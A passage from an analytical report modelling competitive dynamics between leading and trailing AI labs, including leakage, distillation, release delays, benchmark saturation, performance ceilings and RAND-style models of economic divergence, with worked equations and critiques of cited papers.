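A small percentage cut in the follower's own research gains time in proportion to the lead, $\tau$. The same percentage cut in leakage gains time in proportion to $T^* - \tau$, the catch-up time minus the lead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, the two cuts have equal effects, and a 10% cut in either one adds about 0.6 months. If leakage is smaller than Gan assumes, $T^*$ is closer to $\tau$, so chip restrictions, which slow the follower's own research, gain more time than security, which reduces leakage.

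Large cuts in the full model have modest effects.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

Halving a flow that supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress gives the leader less than three extra months. Late in any catch-up, the follower's progress comes mainly from its own research, which keeps getting faster as compute grows. Gan doesn't address what each measure would cost or whether anyone could carry it out. Under his square-root rule, chip restrictions would have to cut research compute by 44% to slow research by 25%, and nobody knows what it would take to halve the leaks from a lab whose staff can resign and join a competitor.

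### Leakage also changes how hard labs try

So far, each lab has done its own research at a speed that didn't depend on how much leaked. A real follower can choose between inventing and copying. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2014) model this choice in *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation*, where copying is more productive the further behind a follower is. Some followers in their model choose to stay below the frontier and copy the innovators. A follower like that would trail indefinitely even though it could do better, so the gap would be a poor measure of its abilities.

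Leaders also respond to leakage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the companion paper on racing among domestic labs, compares two extremes. In the first, three identical labs keep all their findings private and compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes the climb first. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. The labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. In the second, every lab publishes each finding at once. No lab can get ahead, so moving faster doesn't help a lab win the prize, and its research raises a danger that it fully shares. The labs then cut capability research to 0.06% of their compute and take 69 months to finish.

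The contrast is partly built in, because Gan set the value of a head start so that secretive labs would choose to spend exactly half their compute. He also leaves out what labs earn from customers, which would give them a reason to keep improving even when competitors copy everything. Still, leakage plausibly makes the leader spend less on research. More leakage raises $\delta$ in the threshold $\varepsilon g_L > \delta$, and it would then lower $g_L$ too. The effect on spending would be weaker between real labs, which keep some research private and publish the rest late. Gan notes that a lab that delays publication keeps its head start during the delay, and so keeps some of its reason to race.

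## What if the follower's research is also sped up by AI?

A follower can do its research with people alone, with its own AI, or with AI it buys from the leader. Let $A$ be the ability of the AI that does a lab's research, measured on the same scale as software level. If both labs have equal and fixed compute, the one-lab equation gives the follower's pace as

$$g_F = g_0\,A^{\lambda}\,S_F^{-\beta}.$$

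Better AI raises the first factor, $A^\lambda$. The second, $S_F^{-\beta}$, is larger for the follower than for the leader because the follower still has easier improvements to find. We assume for now that no knowledge leaks. Equations and worked numbers without a named source are original to this report.

When the leader stood at the follower's present level, its own AI had ability $S_F$. The follower therefore moves $(A/S_F)^\lambda$ times as fast as the leader did at that level, and the lead time changes at the rate

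$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = 1-\left(\frac{A}{S_F}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

If the follower uses its own AI, $A$ equals $S_F$ and the lead time stays constant. The lead time grows if the follower's help is weaker than its own AI, and shrinks if the help is better.

The table uses the earlier race, with a two-month head start, $r=1.2$, $\lambda=1$ and software that initially doubles every two months. The leader's software is 2.09 times as good as the follower's at the start. The gap ten months later depends on whose AI the follower has been using.

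| AI the follower uses | Lead time | Leader's software divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 months | 235 |
| Its own | 2 months | 6.8 |
| The leader's, one month after the leader first uses it | 1 month | 2.8 |
| The leader's, with no delay | Under two hours | 1.003 |

The first row assumes that the follower's staff do as much research as its AI would have done at level 1. By month ten, the follower's software has reached level 5.1 and is improving at about a fifth of the speed the leader's did at that level, so the follower falls another 0.8 months behind every month. The second row shows the case most two-lab models assume. In Gan's leader-follower model, for example, the follower's research speeds up as its own capability rises, regardless of what the leader sells.

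### Can a follower skip the steps in between?

The last two rows are relevant to Parker Whitfill's objection to the claim that a temporary lead could become durable. Amodei made that claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) about a world in which China cannot get millions of chips, so the claim is partly about compute. Whitfill doubts that self-improvement protects a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, and would take the lead after spending far less on research.

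In this model, a follower does save on research by using the leader's AI. Suppose the leader puts its model on sale as soon as it reaches level 16, when the follower is at level 1. With the values from the table, the leader needed 6.4 months to climb from level 1 to level 16. The follower, using level-16 AI from the first day, needs 2.0 months. With equal compute, the follower's research costs less than a third as much.

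But the leader has kept working during those two months and is now at level 53, even if it has released nothing more. The follower is still behind, though the lead has shrunk from 6.4 months to two.

Whitfill's follower takes the lead only if it has some further advantage. Using GPT-8 for research doesn't give the follower the algorithms that produced GPT-8, so it has to rediscover them, though with much better AI assistance. Even if the follower also obtained the algorithms, the leader would have had GPT-8 first and would already be using it to build GPT-9. The follower could get ahead if the leader paused, or if the follower used its savings to buy more chips than the leader has.

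### What a release delay protects

The release delay, $\ell$, is the time between a lab's first internal use of a model and the date when others can use it. The best AI the follower can buy is then $A(t)=S_L(t-\ell)$. Let $u=\ln(A/S_F)$ be the follower's distance behind the released model, and let $g$ be the pace at which released models improve. Since the leader made each of those improvements with its own model at the time, $g=g_0A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The follower's pace works out as $g\,e^{\beta u}$, so

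$$\frac{du}{dt}=g\left(1-e^{\beta u}\right).$$

If the follower is behind the released model, $u$ is positive and shrinks towards zero, so the follower's lead-time deficit shrinks towards $\ell$. This derivation is original, and it assumes that the follower has as much research compute as the leader, that the leader permits the follower to use the model, and that the follower can afford to.

When the distance $u$ is small, the equation is approximately $du/dt=-\beta g u$, so $u$ halves in $1/\beta$ times the doubling time of released software. At $r=1.2$ and $\lambda=1$, $\beta$ is 0.83, and with a two-month doubling time the distance halves in about 2.4 months. It takes four months if $\lambda$ is 0.6, and eight with Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3. Higher returns also slow the follower's approach. With $\lambda=1$ and $r=1.9$, which is close to the central estimate for language models,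 the distance takes 3.8 months to halve.

The reason for the convergence is easiest to see from a quantity that never changes. Under these assumptions,

$$A^{\beta}-S_F^{\,\beta}=\text{constant}.$$

A lab's $S^\beta$ rises in proportion to the research it has accumulated. Each month the follower does as much research as the leader did $\ell$ months earlier. The follower never makes up the research it missed, but that research becomes a shrinking share of the total.

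A follower that starts less than the release delay $\ell$ behind doesn't benefit from the leader's released model, because its own model is already better. The leader's lead time therefore stays the same. So in the long run, the lead time is the shorter of the original head start and the release delay.

What remains is the progress the leader makes during the delay,

$$G \to \int_{t-\ell}^{t} g_L(s)\,ds \approx g_L\,\ell,$$

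which, like the gap from a fixed head start, widens if $r$ is above 1 and closes if it is below. In the race above, one month of the leader's progress is worth a factor of 1.5 at the start, 2.8 after ten months and about 30 after fourteen. A follower that buys every model a month late therefore halves the lead in time, from two months to one, and still ends up further behind in capability than it began.

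With no delay, the lead disappears, as it does among Gan's domestic labs when they publish everything immediately. Here, though, the follower never sees any of the leader's findings and catches up only by using the same AI.

The lead would also disappear if the leader had to do its research with models as old as the ones on sale, since both labs would then have the same help. Gan simulates such a rule, an "R&D-model lag", in a case where the follower uses its own models. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's development to 68% but, like his late slowdown, raises the global risk, here to 87%.

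### Keeping the best model inside

One objection to Whitfill is that the leader will not sell GPT-8. If the leader never releases a model better than the follower's own, the second row of the table applies and the lead stays at two months. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside knew. The release delay can also differ between customers. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

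A leader that needs customers might instead sell a weaker model and keep the strong one for research. Suppose the model on sale is always half as good as the leader's best. At $r=1.2$, the ratio between the labs' software levels then settles at

$$2^{\,r}=2^{1.2}\approx 2.3.$$

Selling the follower models with a fixed handicap protects the leader less than it seems to. Without access to those models, the ratio between leader and follower would grow without limit, but a fixed handicap holds it at 2.3 however fast the leader goes. A fixed delay protects the leader better once progress is fast, because a month then contains many doublings. To get the same protection from a handicap, the leader would have to sell models that fell further and further short of its own.

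The formula also covers a follower with less compute, because half the chips running the same AI do half the work. If the leader has research compute $C_L$ and the follower has $C_F$, the follower ends up behind the best released model by a factor of $(C_L/C_F)^r$. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the ratio between two labs were the same, the follower would end up behind by a factor of about 18. If compute for experiments counts as much as AI labour, the factor is over 300.

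Anthropic argues in the same paper that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. With $r$ at 1 or above, this holds in the model as long as the follower has to rely on its own AI. If the follower can run the leader's released models, the compute advantage still produces a large gap, but the gap stops growing except for the progress made during the release delay. Anthropic sells such models and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in conclusions about both model access and compute advantages.

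### Forbidding rivals to use it

Whitfill guessed that people expect OpenAI to ban GPT-8 from helping competitors. He asked whether anyone had shown how OpenAI could do this, legally or technically.

A follower can benefit from a leader's AI through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, report that all the major language-model companies' terms now prohibit distillation for a competing model. In their analysis, a competitor buys outputs at the incumbent's ordinary price, then chooses the quality and price of its own model. If the chance of detection rises with the amount the competitor distils, a large enough finite penalty always stops distillation completely. This may hurt users, because an incumbent without competition can charge monopoly prices.

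Raising the incumbent's price is a less reliable way to deter distillation. In the case Sen and colleagues solve exactly, a higher price makes the competitor distil more up to a threshold and less beyond it. While the incumbent is cheap, the competitor can't win on price and has to offer good quality.

Sen and colleagues suggest that if the incumbent can't detect distillation, it should release a cheap distilled model of its own, which can drive the competitor out of the market or discourage it from distilling so much. In a research race this could backfire, because the competitor could use the cheap model for its own research.

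Whitfill's follower can use GPT-8 without distilling it, by asking it to write training code, find bugs and suggest experiments. Those requests look much like any other software company's, so a ban on them would be harder to police than a ban on bulk copying. The volume of requests might still reveal the follower. To match the leader's AI workforce, it has to buy about as much AI labour as the leader uses for its own research, and the leader would probably notice a customer that large. The leader could also ration access. A follower that gets only half the AI labour it wants, and has nothing to fill the gap, falls back to the same factor of 2.3.

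Rationing and bans both fail if the follower has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it can then run as many copies as its own chips allow. The leader also can't control what other labs sell. If a second lab is two months behind the leader and releases everything immediately, the follower's effective delay is two months, however secretive the leader is.

### Faster copying

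AI can also help a follower imitate. It might read published papers, reconstruct a method from a few hints, or adapt leaked code to different hardware. This raises the diffusion rate $\delta$ without changing the follower's original research. If AI help doubled $\delta$ from Gan's 10.6% to 21.2% a month, a follower that only copied would trail a steady leader by 4.7 months instead of 9.4. With $r=1.2$, $\lambda=1$ and a follower that uses its own AI, the leader would pull away only once its software doubled in under 17 days, compared with about 1.1 months at the original $\delta$.

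Faster copying helps least late in a catch-up, when little is left to learn. Sen and colleagues also build a ceiling into distillation. A competitor that buys $n$ tokens of output reaches a quality of

$$q = q_{\max}-\frac{k}{n^{t}}, \qquad 0<t<1,$$

where $k$ measures how inefficiently it learns and $q_{\max}$ is always below the quality of the incumbent's model. If $t$ is one half, each halving of the remaining shortfall takes four times as many tokens. They justify the ceiling by arguing that distillation creates no information that the original model lacked. That seems reasonable for pure copying, but it doesn't bind a lab that adds research of its own.

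A distilled model may also be worse at research than its test scores suggest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that imitation transfers a model's answers but not its ability to recover from its own mistakes. Labs now train leading models largely by reinforcement learning, so these models also learn from their own bad attempts. A model that has only copied good answers tends to go wrong on long tasks, which make up much of AI research. A follower might therefore close most of the gap on benchmarks while $A$, the ability that matters for its next model, stays well behind. The same paper reports that leading labs slow down accounts when they detect automated extraction and disrupt the proxy networks that hide it.

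Nobody appears to have measured either effect at a trailing lab. The figures on research automation that Chan and colleagues collect come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and even those companies report unevenly. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thinks the lead could be 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic is an interested party. Its estimate also combines the effects of copying and access to compute, so it doesn't provide a value for $\delta$.

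An observed lag also can't show how much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and how much from its own research. In Gan's variations on a six-month lag, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed in the main scenario, at 42% when copying supplies about half as much of its progress, and at 71% when it copies nothing and growing compute makes up the difference. Better security at the leading lab would badly slow the follower in the main scenario but wouldn't affect the one that copies nothing, even though both are six months behind.

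## Do performance ceilings and the choice of measure change the answer?

Two people watching the same race can disagree about whether the leader is pulling away because they measure its lead differently. Take the earlier race with low returns to research ($r=0.7$, $\lambda=1$), in which software at first doubles every two months and the leader has a two-month head start. Suppose both labs' models also sit a test, on which a model of software level $S$ scores

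$$100\times\frac{S^2}{S^2+16}\ \text{percent}.$$

The score passes 50% at level 4 and can never exceed 100%. As before, equations and worked numbers without a named source are original.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Lead time | Ratio | Difference | Gap in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2 months | 1.83 | 0.8 | 11.5 points |
| 5 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2 months | 1.44 | 1.6 | 18.0 points |
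| 10 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 2 months | 1.30 | 2.5 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 29.5 | 25.0 | 2 months | 1.18 | 4.6 | 0.7 points |

The lead time stays constant, the ratio shrinks and the absolute difference grows. The gap in test scores widens for a while and then almost disappears.

When each lab uses its own AI on equal chips, the leader's pace divided by the follower's is $(S_L/S_F)^{\varepsilon}$, so the feedback loop depends on the ratio $S_L/S_F$, not on the absolute difference or the test score. But a customer, a general or a regulator may care about something else, such as whether a model can do a particular job.

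### When efficiency gains reach everyone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked who benefits when AI gets cheaper to train. They write a model's performance $p$ as

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big),$$

where $i$ is the money a developer spends on training compute, $f_h$ converts money into computation and $f_a$ converts computation into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

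These gains lower the cost of a given level of performance each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy a better AI model each year (the performance effect). In this formal model, the biggest spender therefore reaches each new capability first and keeps its advantage, because it has reached more advanced capabilities by the time smaller developers catch up to that one.

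When performance has a ceiling, smaller developers can catch up with the leader. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains do almost nothing for the best developer but still help developers below the ceiling. The ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that has a fixed set of commands and works no better when its model learns rare words.

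Pilz and colleagues draw their curves only to illustrate the argument, so their model doesn't estimate how long catching up takes. They also note that the leader can stay dominant after its performance advantage fades if it has locked customers into its products, or if it competes in a field such as algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage wins the whole trade.

### Diminishing returns without a visible ceiling

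Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on a similar argument. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of text. With $C$ as training compute, they use the fitted law

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155}+1.7.$$

The loss can never fall below 1.7, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run, while the leader starts with the same budget and multiplies it by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4 times better a year and algorithms that get 2.8 times better. After $t$ years the meek model's loss exceeds the leader's by

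$$\Delta L = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[(g_hg_a)^{-\alpha t}-(g_hg_ag_i)^{-\alpha t}\right],$$

where $g_h$, $g_a$ and $g_i$ are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending, $C_0$ is the starting compute, $A$ is 1070 and $\alpha$ is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, so their difference does too. It first rises, and peaks at

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha\ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_hg_ag_i)}{\ln(g_hg_a)}\right).$$

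With these values the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, although the leader by then spends 336,000 times as much, and to 0.012 after twenty. An older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, delays the peak to nine or ten years.

Measured in time, however, the meek developer keeps falling further behind. The logarithm of its effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency gains) grows only 52% as fast as the leader's, so its lag grows by almost half a year every year. After ten years, it has the effective compute that the leader had 4.8 years earlier.

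It is also unclear how small a loss gap must be before it stops mattering. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. They take growth in this number as a sign of convergence. By their formula, it is about 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 220 after twenty years, which is still only a paragraph or two.

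Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but predicting them requires knowing how to add. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether the model applies to systems that learn by trial and error, as leading models now largely do, or from data they generate themselves, since those systems are no longer learning to match a fixed body of human text.

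### Which measures close and which stay open?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, works out how far this result depends on the choice of measure. It again compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. It calls a measure meek if the gap between the developers on that measure eventually shrinks to zero, and mighty if it doesn't.

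Any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers climb towards the same bound. A measure $P$ without a bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\ln\ln C}=0.$$

This holds for measures whose growth is regular enough. The double logarithm arises from exponential growth in compute. If the developers' compute grows as $b^t$ and $a^t$, the logarithms are $t\ln b$ and $t\ln a$, and the difference between them keeps growing. Taking the logarithm again makes the difference constant, at $\ln(\ln b/\ln a)$. Under any measure that grows more slowly than the double logarithm, the gap shrinks toward zero.

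Even an unbounded measure can show a closing gap when two labs keep a constant ratio between their software levels $S$, as identical labs do at $r=1$. The gap closes if the measure grows more slowly than $\ln S$, stays constant if it grows in proportion to $\ln S$, and widens if it grows faster.

Many familiar measures come in pairs, one bounded and one unbounded. A chess program's win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, but its Elo rating, which predicts win rates, may rise for much longer. A phone and a supercomputer can both beat every human at chess, so their results against people no longer show a gap, but the supercomputer still has an advantage when they play each other.

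Fogelson and colleagues give another example from METR's data. They assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with the leader when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Their constants give these values:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's |
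|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap would grow to about 34 points after three and a half years and then nearly vanish. Measured by the longest project an engineer could hand over, it would keep growing, from 42 minutes to about seven working years. Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised, and the time horizon METR measures has recently doubled faster than every seven months.

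Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it however small its margin. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such cases from their framework.

None of these three papers models AI that speeds up its own developer's research. In all three, efficiency improves at a given rate and the improvements reach everyone. Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that leaders might use automated researchers to improve their own efficiency further. Fogelson and colleagues note that secret algorithms would slow catch-up, but that bounded measures would still converge in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. The papers therefore support a claim about measurement more than a forecast about labs that automate research.

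### What a capped test can hide

In the race with $r=1.2$, the leader initially scores 15.5 points more than the follower on the first test in this section. Ten months later, the leader's software has gone from 2.1 to 6.8 times as good as the follower's, but the gap in scores has shrunk to 0.05 points. The follower now fails about one question in 1,900, and the leader about one in 90,000.

That difference would matter a great deal in research. If a project takes 10,000 steps, each as hard as a test question, and a single mistake ruins it, the leader's AI would finish 89% of such projects and the follower's would finish 0.6%. Real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the actual gap would be smaller, but long projects still reveal differences that short questions don't. Gundlach and colleagues find the same pattern when they require several correct answers in a row. The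 bigger developer keeps its advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

Test designers call this problem saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score near the highest level observed and can't be statistically distinguished. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measures a benchmark's usefulness by the spread of scores among models from the same period, which falls to zero as the best models approach the cap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. Newer benchmarks are only somewhat better, with 43% of those less than two years old saturated to that degree, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

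So a narrowing gap near the top of a test is weak evidence that a follower is catching up in research. A tie between the top models well below the maximum score, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls stagnation, is better evidence because the ceiling can't explain it. Even then, the test has to measure something that research needs.

### A limit on software progress

A cap on a test has no effect on how fast the labs work, but a limit on software itself would slow them down. A simple way to add one to the two-lab model is to multiply the pace by the share of the distance still to go, measured in doublings:

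$$g = g_0\,S^{\varepsilon}\left(1-\frac{\ln S}{\ln S_{\max}}\right).$$

With $r$ above 1, the pace rises at first because better AI does more research, then falls because little remains to find. It peaks when software is a factor of $e^{1/\varepsilon}$ below the limit. At $r=1.2$ and $\lambda=1$ that factor is about 400, so a lab that starts closer to the limit than that never accelerates.

The follower still takes the same path as the leader, two months behind. The gap keeps growing briefly after the leader passes its top speed, because the follower is still slower. It peaks when the slowing leader and the accelerating follower reach the same speed. Then the follower is faster, and the gap closes as both approach $S_{\max}$.

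The height of the peak depends mostly on the room for improvement. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits, and that the first factor of 100,000 would only match how efficiently people learn. It also describes scenarios in which rapid progress slows after a factor of about 1,000, or continues to a factor of a million or more. The table applies these three ceilings to the software level in the race with $r=1.2$ and counts months from the follower's start.

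| Room for improvement | Top pace relative to the start | Highest ratio between the labs | Month of the peak | Month when the ratio returns to its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 1.01 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Million-fold | 1.6 | 3.0 | 16 | 24 |
| Trillion-fold | 8.0 | 210 | 21 | 25 |

In the first row, the lead barely grows before it starts to shrink. In the last, the labs have time to reach a much higher speed, and the gap grows to 210. It then falls to about 2 in less than four months, because the follower covers the same stretch as fast as the leader did.

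The peak ratio also depends on the length of the head start. With a trillion-fold limit and a lead of one month instead of two, the ratio peaks at about 16. Stronger returns would raise the peak, while long training runs would lower it. At the top pace in the last row, software doubles every week or so, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that take three months. The calculation also assumes that progress slows gradually. If progress stopped abruptly at the limit instead, the leader would accelerate for longer and the peak would be higher.

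Nobody knows where the performance ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it is 6 to 16 years of progress away at the recent rate, but Davidson calls such estimates "especially speculative". A modest shift in either direction determines whether the leader's advantage becomes negligible or overwhelming before progress reaches the ceiling.

A shared limit also removes the lasting software gap that unequal compute produced in the earlier model, but the labs still have unequal numbers of chips. A leader with twice the compute can still run twice as many copies of an equally good AI, which might be enough to keep its advantage in defence or commerce.

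### Using a gap before it closes

A gap that is certain to close can still have permanent effects. In the trillion-fold case, the leader's software is more than ten times as good as the follower's for about eight and a half months, but in the million-fold case the leader never gets that far ahead. Whether the leader can do anything irreversible depends on how large an advantage it needs and for how long, and on how quickly it can turn better AI into money, weapons or political control.

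Forethought warns that a software intelligence explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company if the leader pulls far enough ahead. It also warns that the people running such a project might use its AI to stage a coup. If a coup succeeded, it wouldn't be undone when the follower later reached the same software level.

Gundlach and colleagues call the period when a few developers are far ahead a "governance window", in which regulators have few organisations to watch and those organisations can develop safety procedures before everyone has similar models. They also see a danger, because the same period lets a small group accumulate power. If they are right that spending more increases the temporary advantage, a developer could spend more to gain time, whether for safety research or to exploit its position.

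The limit may also rise. In Forethought's scenario with the 1,000-fold slowdown, AI later improves the design and production of chips. Forethought expects more and better chips to allow further software improvements. A leader that used its few months ahead to secure the next generation of chips could then start the next round of software improvements with more compute than its rival, even if the two labs' software was equally good by then.

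## Can deployment and reinvestment widen a lead as well?

A lab that sells its models learns from how customers use them, and it can spend the revenue on chips. Both could help a leader pull away even if its AI did no research. The fullest model of these feedback loops is in Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. Its actors are two economic blocs, not labs, and its outcome is the ratio of their incomes per head. Sytsma defines "decisive economic advantage" as a state in which the leader's gains keep producing further gains, so the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter.

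The model's structure applies to labs, which also have technology, customers, chips and income, but its numbers apply less well because Sytsma bases many of them on national economies and older technologies.

### Technology, deployment, hardware and income

Let $x$ be the gap in technology, $z$ the gap in deployment (how much AI labour each bloc puts to work) and $h$ the gap in hardware. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, like $G$. With time in years, and plain letters in place of Sytsma's Greek ones, the model is

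$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x + b\,\min(z,h),$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = c\,x - d\,z - k\,\max(z-h,\,0),$$

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = m\,y - n\,h.$$

In the first equation, the technology gap grows in proportion to its own size at the rate $a$, or decays if $a$ is negative. The gap also grows because the bloc with more AI at work learns more from it, at the rate $b$. The equation uses the minimum of $z$ and $h$ because only deployment that the hardware can support counts.

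In the second equation, better technology encourages wider use ($c$), while imitation and saturated markets shrink the deployment gap ($d$). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the last term reduces it. In the third equation, a richer leader buys more hardware ($m$), but the hardware gap also decays ($n$).

The income gap $y$ depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond at once, $y = x+z$. If capital builds up slowly, technology and deployment at first have only 70% of their full effect on income. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. He relaxes this assumption in an appendix, where the loops through deployment are weaker while people still do much of the work.

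The leader starts with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades, after which only the feedback terms matter.

### Two routes to divergence, and a third through hardware

If $a$ is positive, the technology gap grows by itself and deployment can only add to it. Sytsma calls this the intelligence-explosion route. It resembles the earlier two-lab model with leakage, except that $a$ replaces $\varepsilon g_L - \delta$.

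If $a$ is negative, the gap can still grow through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel. Suppose there is plenty of hardware. At the boundary between growth and decay, nothing changes, so $dz/dt = 0$ and the deployment gap is $z = cx/d$. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \left(a+\frac{bc}{d}\right)x.$$

The gap therefore grows if $bc > -a\,d$, meaning that each cycle of deployment and learning adds more than decay removes. Equivalently, the determinant of the coefficient matrix, $-ad-bc$, is negative.

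In an invented example, the technology and deployment gaps both decay at 20% a year. Both start at 0.25, the gap that a six-month head start gives at the middle of Sytsma's range. The table sets $b$ and $c$ equal.

| $b$ and $c$ | Leader's income divided by follower's, at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 3.9 | 40 |
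| 0.4 | 1.65 | 40 | 700 billion |

The last figure is absurd, but it follows from the equations. Above the threshold, the logarithm of the ratio grows exponentially, so the ratio itself grows far faster than exponentially. In Sytsma's simulations, $b$ and $c$ average 0.5.

Hardware usually interrupts this. When the leader can't deploy more AI without more chips, the hardware gap sets realised deployment and, with fast capital, income becomes $y = x+h$. The same steps then give divergence if

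$$b\,m > -a\,(n-m),$$

provided $n$ is larger than $m$. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more again. A shortage of chips can thus protect the leader, because the richer side finds it easier to overcome. Slow capital doesn't move this boundary, since at the boundary capital has had time to adjust, but it does delay the income gap.

### Four thousand simulated races

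Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for every combination of head start and capital regime, drawing the other inputs at random.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Leader at least 100 times richer by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 57% |
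| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap after 20 years means the leader's economy grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, which diverge by less, the leader is on average only about 30% richer at year 20, so "divergent" includes some very mild outcomes.

A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, but it makes a hundredfold gap more common. Of the 2,024 runs that reached it, 1,942 (96%) had positive technology feedback. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment and two through the development flywheel alone. Sytsma's summary post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with positive technology feedback and about 14.5 years without it.

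### What the ranges decide in advance

Sytsma draws $a$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5% of that range, so the choice of range alone makes 62.5% of draws diverge. The shares in the table are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't offer them as forecasts. The summary post nevertheless concludes from them that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", which is hard to support when the assumptions determine most of the result.

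Even the 20% share of runs in which the gap closes follows almost entirely from the parameter ranges. In 37.5% of draws, $a$ is negative, and the hardware condition holds in about 47% of those. It fails in the other 53%, which is about 20% of all draws. This calculation and the other checks below are original to this report.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had positive technology feedback, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who gave positive feedback a one-in-ten chance but kept all of Sytsma's other assumptions would get about 13% overall instead of 51%.

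The flywheel's condition, $bc > -ad$, holds in 86% of the draws with negative $a$, although Sytsma says that the flywheel occupies a narrow region of the possible values. It is rare, though, for a bloc to go around this loop for long without running short of hardware. A technology that needed few chips to deploy would give very different results.

### An upper bound in the wrong place

The value 0.50 for the strongest technology feedback has a more serious problem. Sytsma starts from Forethought's estimate that software doubles every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He assumes that automation makes this four times faster for the leader only, that half of software progress counts towards technology and that a quarter of the extra speed survives diffusion. So

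$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4-1) \times 1.4 = 0.53,$$

which he rounds down.

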